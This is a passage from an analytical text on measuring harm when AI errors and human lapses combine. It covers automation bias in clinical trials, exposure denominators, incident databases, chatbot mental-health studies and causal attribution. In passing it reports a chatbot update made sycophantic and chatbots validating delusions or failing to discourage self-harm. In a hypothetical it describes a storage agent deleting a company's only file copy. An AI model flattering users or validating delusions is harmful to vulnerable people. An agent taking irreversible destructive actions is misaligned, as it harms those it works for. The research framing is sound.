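Passing even the strict test does not show how the two errors work together. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a disease that needs two independent stages, each with a 1 per cent chance. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2 per cent, and another raises the chance of the second to 5 per cent. The disease then affects 0.01 per cent of people with neither exposure, 0.02 or 0.05 per cent with one, and 0.10 per cent with both. These figures pass the strict test, even though neither exposure affects the other's stage. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*,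 a guide for researchers, warns that neither adding nor multiplying risks points to a particular biological mechanism.

An AI tool that suggests a wrong dose and a doctor who skips the check fit this two-stage pattern. The two errors can interact strongly even if the doctor would have skipped the check whatever the tool suggested, so a large interaction is not evidence that the tool made the doctor careless.

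### When the AI's error causes the lapse

Sometimes the AI's error does make the human's lapse more likely, for example when a wrong answer comes with a persuasive explanation. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* summarises, separates this effect from the rest. Suppose that the hospital's doctors skip the check in 10 per cent of cases when the tool is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. The average risk is then 1.1 per cent with right advice and 9.8 per cent with wrong advice. If there is no confounding, the difference of 8.7 points splits as follows:

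| Source of the extra harm | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI error, even if the doctor checks | 3 − 1 | 2.0 |
| AI error combined with lapses that would have happened anyway | 16 × 10% | 1.6 |
| AI error combined with lapses it caused | 16 × 30% | 4.8 |
| Lapses the AI error caused, through their separate effect | 1 × 30% | 0.3 |

More than half of the harm from wrong advice, 5.1 of the 8.7 points, comes through lapses that the wrong advice caused. A hospital that recorded only "doctor failed to check" would miss this. To estimate this share of the harm, researchers need to know how often people skip the check with right and with wrong advice, and how often patients come to harm.

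### Human judgement, AI advice and final decision

Researchers usually can't observe whether someone checked, so many of them record three things they can observe. They ask for a person's own judgement, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted all eight in seven clinical studies. In the largest, 21 specialists used a real AI tool to diagnose growths in 504 video clips of the bowel:

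| Human's first judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Type | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 954 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 827 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error, corrected | 245 |
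| Right | Right | Wrong | New error | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | No error | 6,464 |

The over-reliance row comes closest to interaction harm. The specialist had the right answer but gave it up after seeing the AI's wrong advice, so the wrong decision probably required both the AI's error and the specialist's deference. In the under-reliance row, the AI gave the right answer and the human rejected it, so the AI did not contribute to the error.

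The specialists over-relied in 540 (36 per cent) of the 1,494 cases where they started out right and the AI was wrong. But researchers define over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes it as accepting incorrect advice. Taken literally, that includes the 1,126 shared errors and raises the rate to 1,666 of 2,865, or 58 per cent.

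In the other six studies, under-reliance on the AI was more common than automation bias, or over-reliance, often by a wide margin. When 12 radiologists judged knee scans, for instance, there were 238 cases of under-reliance and 21 of over-reliance. People who have to answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend their answer, so this result may not carry over to doctors who see the advice straight away. Campagner and colleagues found that humans with AI were more accurate than both the humans alone and the AI alone in only three of the seven studies.

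### When the human and the AI agreed from the start

Shared errors account for more than half of the bowel study's wrong final decisions (1,126 of 2,090). In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain that we can't infer reliance on the AI from such cases, because a person who agreed with it from the start may have kept their own opinion.

The AI could still have done harm. Of the 1,371 errors that both the specialists and the AI made, the specialists corrected 245, even though the AI's answer had matched their first one. They might have corrected more if it had not matched. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group that takes a second look without any advice.

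The doctor in the prescribing example formed no opinion before seeing the suggested dose, so the case doesn't fit into the table. Reading the kidney results would probably have led the doctor to the right dose, which would make this over-reliance, but that is a counterfactual rather than an observation. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a judgement before showing advice and 4 showed the advice at once, with some doing both.

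Even a recorded first judgement may not be independent of the AI. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of an AI tool. One version of the tool was trained on data with too many dengue cases. They noticed that repeated use of the tool could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. They also found that the tool's bias reinforced people's tendency to ignore how rare a disease is, and vice versa. Some of what the table records as human error may therefore have come from the AI if the person had used it for a long time.

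### Experiments with wrong advice

In controlled experiments, researchers avoid some of these problems by choosing when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

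Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both scores include three other cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 62 per cent on the three flawed cases, a drop of 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. Some of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on helpful advice.

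In a British breast-screening study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 experienced readers examined 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, examined the same ones with a commercial AI tool. The tool's errors were real, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that it got wrong. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool.

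The readers therefore missed 29 per cent of these cancers without AI and 61 per cent with it. If we treat the medians as averages, at least 32 of every 61 misses with AI, about half, would not have happened without the tool. Readers might have missed the rest anyway, as in the shared-error row.

Eye-tracking may help explain how this happened. When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The researchers, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), took this as a sign of "reduced search effort". If so, the AI's error helped cause the human lapse, which puts these cases in the third row of the four-way split. The difference is small, though, and may reflect the order of the readings, since those with AI always came second.

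False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases without cancer where the AI marked something suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 21 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious on their own, but only two did with the AI. Wrong advice does not always make people's decisions worse, which is another reason to prefer the stricter test for interaction.

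Other mammogram studies altered or invented the AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

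AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study, led by Filippo Pesapane, that also tested a possible remedy. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category on the radiologists' scale for grading suspicion. The radiologists followed 36.1 per cent of the altered recommendations when the advice came first, and gave up a correct first answer in 33.9 per cent of the altered cases when it came after their own reading. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17 or 18 per cent. But everyone saw the heatmaps last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

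Outside medicine, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested lay people on questions about which an AI model had little confidence. Some participants saw the model's top two answers, with explanations. Their accuracy was higher than that of people who had no help, by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

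So, unlike in the British mammography study, wrong suggestions did not make these people measurably worse than they would have been alone. But they seldom corrected the AI's mistakes, and they tended to stick with its first answer even when its second was correct. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but part of the reason may be that the questions were hard. In the wider test, the AI was wrong and most of the unaided humans were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions.

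The measured effect also depends on which decision the researchers score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast imaging trainees graded scans and then recommended what to do next. When they graded a scan correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's care to follow the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. Scoring only the grades would have missed these errors.

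### Which cells the experiments fill

All these designs compare right with wrong advice, but they differ in what else they include:

| Experiment | Includes people without AI? | Records a first judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Pakistan | No | No |
| British screening readers | Yes, the same people | Yes, six weeks earlier |
| Radiologists told of a new AI product | No | No |
| Radiologists with heatmaps | Yes, the same people | Yes, just before the advice in half the altered cases |
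| Lay people shown two answers | Yes, mostly different people | No |
| The seven clinical studies | First judgements only | Yes |

None of them gives a separate figure for each of the hospital table's four cells. A group given right advice includes people who checked and people who didn't, so its result mixes *R*₀₀ and *R*₀₁. A group given wrong advice mixes *R*₁₀ and *R*₁₁. In the invented hospital, wrong advice led to harm in 9.8 per cent of cases because 40 per cent of doctors skipped the check. The figure could also be 9.8 per cent if checking made no difference, in which case there might be no interaction.

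People without AI don't belong in any of the four cells, because the table's baseline is an AI that is present and right. Against that baseline, bad advice is blamed for the loss of any help good advice would have given, whereas against a baseline of no advice, it is blamed only for making people do worse than they would have on their own.

Filling all four cells would take an experiment with four groups, in which researchers assign both the quality of the advice and whether participants can check it. Half of the participants would have to work through the evidence before answering, and the other half would have too little time to do so. The heatmap study comes closest, because it varied the advice and gave readers heatmaps for checking it, but nobody had to use them.

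### Susceptibility and frequency

Inserting errors into the AI's advice shows how likely people are to go wrong when the AI does, but not how often that happens in practice, because the researchers choose the error rate. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the misled group in Pakistan, in 28 of the 60 British mammograms, and in 30 per cent of the cases in the heatmap study. AuntMinnieEurope notes that 30 per cent is far higher than a working clinical system would produce.

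If radiologists follow wrong advice 36 per cent of the time and the advice is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, they are misled in about 11 per cent of all cases. With a tool that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the figure would be 0.7 per cent. This assumes that radiologists are just as likely to follow wrong advice when errors are rare. They could become more likely to follow it, because people who have seen the tool succeed for months may stop checking, or less likely, because a real patient is at stake and a colleague may review the decision.

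A tool's overall effect also depends on how much its right advice helps. If right advice raises accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 32, the tool improves accuracy overall as long as it errs in fewer than about 13 per cent of cases. A tool can therefore do more good than harm even if an experiment shows that its wrong advice greatly reduces accuracy.

Interaction harm depends on how often the AI errs and the human lapses in the same case, which can't be worked out from the separate rates of error and lapse alone. Suppose the tool errs in 2 per cent of cases and doctors skip the check in 10 per cent. If the two are unrelated, both happen in 20 of every 10,000 cases, and the 16-point interaction adds about 3 harmed patients. If doctors skip the check every time the tool errs, both happen in 200 cases, and the interaction adds 32. Only records of actual use can show which is closer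 to the truth.

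## Exposure and comparison groups for clinical tools, chatbots and software agents

To learn how often an AI error and a human lapse coincide, researchers must first count the occasions when both could have happened. For driverless cars, they can count miles driven. Clinical tools, chatbots and software agents have no such obvious unit, and the choice of unit can change which of two tools looks safer. For these systems, researchers also lack a ready comparison group like the not-at-fault drivers in crash records.

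### What would replace the mile

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) compares three units for clinical AI. A model output is any score, prediction or alert the software produces, whether or not anyone sees it, and one hospital stay can generate hundreds. An AI-assisted decision consists of a recommendation from the tool and a clinician's response to it. A patient encounter counts if an AI system was active at any point, even if the clinician didn't know.

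Suppose a hospital runs two tools for a year. Tool A monitors patients continuously and sends alerts, and Tool B answers doctors' questions:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed patients | 12 | 6 |
| Model outputs | 1,200,000 | 20,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| **Harm per 100,000 outputs** | 1 | 30 |
| **Harm per 1,000 decisions** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
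| **Harm per 1,000 encounters** | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Tool A looks 30 times safer than Tool B per output, Tool B looks three times safer per decision, and the two look about equally safe per encounter. The number of outputs is the easiest of these units to inflate. If Tool A recalculated its scores twice as often, its rate per output would halve, but no patient would be safer.

Decisions are a better unit for studying automation bias, because they are where advice can change care. Santoro notes that most electronic health records don't mark them, though better logging could fix that. But a rate per decision can miss silent failures. If Tool A fails to send an alert for a patient with a dangerous infection, there is no recommendation and so no decision to count. A rate per encounter includes that case, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. A hospital probably needs the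 rate per encounter to decide whether to keep a tool, and the rate per decision to decide how to train its doctors.

Exposure to a chatbot can be measured in users, conversations or hours of use. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in each of two years, and the harms linked to it rise from 100 to 200. Over the same period, conversations rise from 50 million to 100 million, and hours of use from 10 million to 30 million. Harm per user has doubled, harm per conversation is unchanged, and harm per hour has fallen by a third. Conversations suit harms that one bad answer can cause, such as a wrong drug dose, while hours or users suit harms that build up over weeks.

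Software agents carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. If two agents each do something harmful once in 10,000 actions, but one needs 20 actions per task and the other 200, harm occurs in about 0.2 per cent of the first agent's tasks and 2 per cent of the second's. Someone choosing between the agents should therefore compare their rates of harm per task. The rate per action is more useful for deciding which steps need human approval, and it should preferably count only actions that are hard to undo, since reading a file offers far less opportunity for harm than deleting one.

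### People exposed without using AI

Researchers can use any of these units only if they know who was exposed. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, the pollution in the shared air, and personal exposure, the amount one person takes in. Personal AI exposure is direct, deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient AI exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they choose to use AI, such as an algorithm that handles insurance claims or sets the order in which emergency room patients are seen. The driver behind the driverless car in the braking example also had ambient exposure.

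People who don't use an AI system may still be exposed to it, so comparing users with non-users can understate the risk it adds. Suppose a system doubles the risk of some harm from 1 to 2 per cent, and a study compares patients who use it with patients who don't. If half of the non-users have doctors who rely on the same system, the non-users' average risk is 1.5 per cent, and the relative risk appears to be 1.33 instead of 2.

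A survey can roughly measure personal exposure, but people can't report exposure to an algorithm they never knew about. Parikh and colleagues therefore suggest following individuals over time for personal exposure and comparing places or periods for ambient exposure. They also warn that generative systems adapt to each user, so two people who report "daily use" of a chatbot may have had very different exposures.

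### What incident databases can support

Much of the public record of AI harm consists of databases built from news reports. Their counts may rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists write about it more. California has a good independent record for checking such databases, because it requires companies that test automated vehicles to report collisions to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

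Each month in each record was assigned to one of six phases modelled on epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated" (a steady level of harm held down by controls). The two records had the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance, so agreement beyond chance was low (kappa 0.062).

Some of the mismatch was unavoidable because the news database had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, while the state received at least one report every month. The two could therefore have agreed at most 46 per cent of the time. But even in the months when the news database had an incident, they agreed only about a third of the time. The news database also showed none of the shifts that appeared in the collision record in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

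The news database is still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know an industry can read its reports for signs of change, and they picked out Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's entry and exit. They did this with hindsight, which makes the method look easier than it would be at the time.

A count is much more useful when researchers know what share of events it captures. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, so an analyst can correct the count for unreported collisions. Wei and Heim also say that independent AI databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents.

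Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and exposure separately and comparing how fast each grows. In their main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of these in which the AI encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them:

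| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The framework classifies this trajectory as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, it gives that label a weight of 59 per cent, with 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating". A trajectory is "escalating" when harm per use is rising and exposure is not falling.

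The two estimates are not fully independent, because nobody had counted the harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to American users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. The fall in risk per conversation is therefore the improvement in one company's test results, weighted by use. The calculation also holds the share of users in distress constant, so it can't show whether chatbots make more people suicidal.

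The news databases added almost nothing to these estimates. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from one database, the remaining entries described one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

### Device problems and use problems

Medical devices have a more formal record. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the regulator, the FDA, about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports, and most reports concerned either a system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor.

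This concentration is little evidence of quality without figures on how often people used each device. Babic and colleagues suggest that these manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. The categories were also unreliable. Both events in the "death" category involved patients whose deaths were reportedly unrelated to the device, and some user errors were recorded as malfunctions.

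*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, found no single estimate in the literature of AI-related harm in healthcare that used a denominator. Among the evidence it covers is an analysis of 266 FDA reports from 2015 to 2021 on devices that use machine learning. That analysis separated problems with the device from problems with its use:

| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient was harmed |
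|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were 4.2 times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). But this compares reports, not uses of a device, and manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports. Manufacturers have to report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but they may never hear about a nurse's harmless mistake. If only one in ten harmless use problems were reported, the true number would be 80 instead of 8. Harm would then have occurred in 10 of 90 use problems, or 11 per cent, slightly below the figure for device problems.

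"Device problem" also covers much more than AI error. Only 25 of the 248 device problems were algorithm errors, in which the software produced a wrong result from its data. Most of the others were problems getting data into the device, such as a mammography machine stopping mid-scan.

The analysts gave each report a single main problem, as NHTSA's researchers did when they chose one critical reason for a crash. In one case, a user gave a patient the insulin the software recommended but not the carbohydrate that should have gone with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. The patient might have been safe if either the recommendation or the user's action had been different, but a single category can't record that. To find interaction harm, analysts would need report forms that record the AI's error and the human's lapse separately.

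### Chatbots and the people who seek them out

Confounding is the greatest danger when comparing chatbot users with non-users, because people may turn to chatbots when they are already unwell. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) found that a fifth of American adolescents and young adults used them for mental health advice. Suppose a tenth of people are distressed, and that 40 per cent of this group use a chatbot and 2 per cent have a crisis. Among everyone else, 10 per cent use a chatbot and 0.1 per cent have a crisis. Even if the chatbot has no effect, its users will have about three times the risk of non-users, which exceeds the doubled risk that some courts accept as evidence of causation.

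Most published evidence on severe harm comes from collections of cases, which have no comparison group. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that a support group had gathered through its website, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four accounts described a suicide. The raters agreed only moderately on who had delusions (kappa = 0.52).

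Among users writing about themselves, 55 per cent mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9 per cent of the accounts by others. Morrin and colleagues present the results as an early warning and make no claim about how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

Health records avoid some of this self-selection. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found them for 126 patients and judged the chatbot use potentially harmful for 38, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness or for company. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes of potential harm increased clearly over time. Some of the increase may have come from staff paying more attention to chatbots,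 since nobody asked patients about them systematically.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt, an American hospital system, and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Raters classed 28 of them as having "AI psychosis" and judged that the chatbot had amplified an existing problem in 64 per cent of those cases. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to a chatbot. Evidently, people can develop delusions about AI without using a chatbot. A belief that the AI was conscious, the most common theme among the delusions in Morrin and colleagues' accounts, therefore does not by itself show that a chatbot produced the delusion.

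Two surveys of American adults had comparison groups, though they studied depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured use and symptoms at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) followed adults over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*. An emulated trial analyses observational data as though it came from a randomised trial, with a common starting point and adjustments for differences between the groups. Of the 19,099 adults at the start, 15 per cent used generative AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others on a depression scale from 0 to 27 (confidence interval 0.94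 lower to 0.59 higher).

This is fairly good evidence against a large average effect, and it fits the idea that depressed people use AI more. It is weak evidence about rare, severe harm. If frequent use made one person in 1,000 worse by 10 points, the average score would rise by only 0.01 points. Only 16 per cent of participants returned for the follow-up, and those who had become seriously ill may have been the least likely to return. The data end in January 2025, and the survey counted AI use of any kind, including for work or school.

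### Outcomes the tool cannot affect

In traffic, a driver who makes a mistake hits other drivers more or less at random. Patients and chatbot users are not selected this way, because doctors and users decide for themselves when to use a tool. Researchers therefore have to find another comparison that shares the background risk but that the tool cannot affect.

One candidate is a second outcome that the tool is unlikely to affect, like the rear impacts in studies of automatic braking. In the invented hospital where doctors used an AI tool mostly for frail patients, harm was twice as common with the tool as without it. Suppose the researchers also count chest infections, which a dosing tool can hardly cause, and find 40 among the 1,000 patients treated with the tool and 20 among the 1,000 treated without it. Infections were also twice as common with the tool, so frailty probably explains the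 difference in harm.

Dividing the risk ratio for dosing harm by the risk ratio for infection separates the tool's effect from differences between patients only if those differences affect both outcomes equally. If frailty doubled the risk of dosing harm but tripled the risk of infection, the result would be 0.67, and a tool with no effect would seem to protect patients.

A suitable outcome is harder to find for chatbots, because people ask them about nearly everything. A conversation could affect sleep, drinking or whether someone takes their medication. A safer choice is something that happened before the person began using the chatbot. If people who later became heavy users already had three times as many self-harm emergencies as the comparison group in the year before they started, a threefold difference afterwards would not be evidence of harm. If the difference grew to 4.5 times, the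 1.5-fold increase would need explaining. The chatbot might be responsible, or people might tend to start using one just as their lives get worse.

### Each person as their own control

Comparing people with themselves removes every difference that stays constant, such as age, personality or a long-standing illness. The model for this design is Redelmeier and Tibshirani's *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (1997). They used billing records to check whether each of 699 Toronto drivers who owned a mobile phone and had been in a collision had been on the phone in the ten minutes before it. They then checked the same ten minutes on the previous day.

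Drivers who were on the phone both times, or neither time, provided no information about the effect of phone use. Of the rest, 157 had used the phone only before the crash and 24 only on the previous day, a ratio of 6.5. But some drivers had probably not been driving at that time the day before, so they had less reason to use a phone meant for the car. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that phone use made a collision 4.3 times as likely (3.0 to 6.5).

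A hospital could apply the design to doctors by comparing each doctor's prescriptions on days when the AI tool worked with those on days when it was out of order. The comparison works if breakdowns are unrelated to how busy the hospital is. The British screening readers were also their own controls, but in an experiment in which they judged the same mammograms with and without AI.

Software agents allow an even closer comparison. An engineer can restore the original files and run the same task again with a different version of the agent, or with a human approving each step. The engineer needs to repeat the runs because the agent may not act the same way twice. Some conditions can't be restored, such as the state of a live website or of a person who has already received a message.

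To study whether chatbots contribute to self-harm, researchers could compare a person's conversations in the 24 hours before an emergency with those in the same hours a week earlier. They would need the chatbot company's logs and the medical records of the same people. Suppose that 90 people had used the chatbot only before the emergency and 30 only a week earlier. The ratio of 3 could mean that the conversations brought on the crisis, or that people turned to the chatbot for help as they got worse. The phone study largely avoided this problem, because an approaching crash does not usually make a driver pick up the phone.

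One check would be to look at something else the person does when distressed, such as messaging friends. If those messages also tripled, distress would be the more likely explanation for both increases. The design also works best for effects that come and go quickly. In Morrin and colleagues' accounts, the median length of chatbot use, where known, was 12 months. Comparing one day with another would miss a delusion that had developed over most of a year.

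### A change of model version

When a company replaces a chatbot's model for all its users at once, their exposure changes for reasons unrelated to their health. Parikh and colleagues recommend using changes in models and policies as natural experiments of this kind. Comparing harm just before and just after the change separates the behaviour of the software from the characteristics of its users, provided that nothing else relevant changed at the same time and users did not switch products in response.

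In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to its GPT-4o model had made it too sycophantic, or ready to flatter and agree. Morrin and colleagues note that most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. They also note that the number of users was growing and that ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations that April. Either could produce the same pattern. The support group began collecting accounts in August 2025, so most of the harms reported to it were likely to be recent. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it is unlikely to explain six months of cases, although GPT-4o itself remained in use.

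The Vanderbilt study similarly reports that most of its cases of AI psychosis came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But its search ran from December 2022 to April 2026, and more than half of that period came after the release, so most cases would too even if the number per month had never changed.

Abraham and colleagues used a related design to study deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. They estimated that reported incidents fell significantly below the expected level after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the monthly counts were close to zero throughout that period, so they had little room to fall.

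A proper version study of chatbots would need to link health records to chatbot use, because an effect on users can be hard to detect in national totals. Suppose a country has 10,000 emergency visits for self-harm a week, 1,000 of them by users of a certain chatbot, and a safer version prevents a fifth of those 1,000. The national total falls by 200, or 2 per cent. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100 from week to week, and the seasons may move it by more. Among users, visits fall from 1,000 to 800, while chance would move the count by about 30. But according to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes.

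Clinical tools offer many chances to use the same design. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. A hospital that recorded the version behind each recommendation could compare outcomes before and after an update, as long as it didn't retrain its staff in the same week.

### Staggered introduction

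If places adopt a tool at different times, those that don't have it yet can show what would have happened without it. Suppose one ward starts using an AI tool in March and its rate of harm falls from 20 to 18 per 1,000 patients, while the rate in a similar ward without the tool falls from 20 to 15 over the same months. The first ward improved, but its rate is 3 per 1,000 higher than the comparison would lead us to expect.

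This design separates the tool's effect from changes that reach every ward, such as new guidelines or a mild winter. It assumes the wards would have followed the same course without the tool. The assumption fails if managers install the tool first where harm is already rising, so it is best to choose the order at random. Ambient exposure can also spoil the comparison, for instance if doctors who learned from the tool in one ward also work in a ward that doesn't have it yet.

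Economists have used the design to study an earlier technology. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges that had not. They found that access worsened mental health. Because students did not choose when their college got Facebook, the comparison avoids much of the problem of distressed people seeking out the product.

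Chatbots mostly became available to whole countries at once, so researchers can no longer study their first arrival in this way. They could study new versions if companies released them in stages and chose at random who got them first. Suppose a company gives a safer version to half of its 10 million users for a month, and self-harm emergencies normally affect one user in 10,000 a month. The half still waiting would have about 500 emergencies. If the new version prevents a fifth of emergencies, the half using it would have about 400. That difference is more than three times what chance would typically produce. Outside researchers could detect the effect without knowing why anybody had started using the chatbot. However, they would need data from the company on which users got which version, and a lawful way to match those users to hospital records.

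## Where counterfactual attribution breaks down

The but-for test can give a wrong answer, or several conflicting ones, even when investigators know every fact of a case. Staged releases and linked health records would give researchers better estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Better records fix some of the test's failures, but others need an agreed rule, and a few cannot be fixed.

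### When each error was enough

Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy only when a doctor and an AI tool both report a suspicious growth on a scan, a rule meant to reduce false alarms. A patient has a tumour, and both miss it. If either had caught it, the other's miss would still have prevented the biopsy. Neither miss is therefore a but-for cause of the harm, although the two misses are the only things that went wrong. The harm is overdetermined because each miss alone was enough to produce it.

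If the clinic instead ordered a biopsy whenever either of them reported a growth, both misses would be but-for causes, because one correct reading would have saved the patient. Whether the same two errors pass the test therefore depends on how the clinic combines the two opinions.

More data cannot help, because all the facts of the case are already known. One solution is to apply the counterfactual test to the doctor's miss and the tool's miss together, since the patient would have had the biopsy if neither had happened. That is enough when the patient sues a hospital that is responsible for both the doctor and the tool, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the tool's maker blame each other.

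Lawyers have a test for such cases called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), an event is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Under the clinic's first rule, the doctor's miss was sufficient by itself to prevent the biopsy, and so was the tool's. Both are therefore causes, which seems right.

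### When one cause gets there first

A software agent tidying a company's storage deletes the only copy of its customer files at noon. An employee had mistakenly set a script to wipe the same disk at 12:05. If the agent had left the files alone, the company would have lost them five minutes later, so the agent's command is not a but-for cause. The script is not one either, because the files were already gone when it ran. This is preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have done the same.

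The NESS test has trouble with a case that Halpern takes from Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the test. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots and kills her before the poison takes effect. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee that she dies, whether from the poison or from something quicker. Without a precise definition of "sufficient", the test can't be used to explain why the poison isn't a cause.

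Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause avoids this by starting from an explicit model, which lists the relevant events and how each depends on the others. For the lost files, the model has three rules:

- The agent's command removes the files if the agent issues it.
- The script removes the files if it runs and the agent's command has not already removed them.
- The company loses the files if either one removes them.

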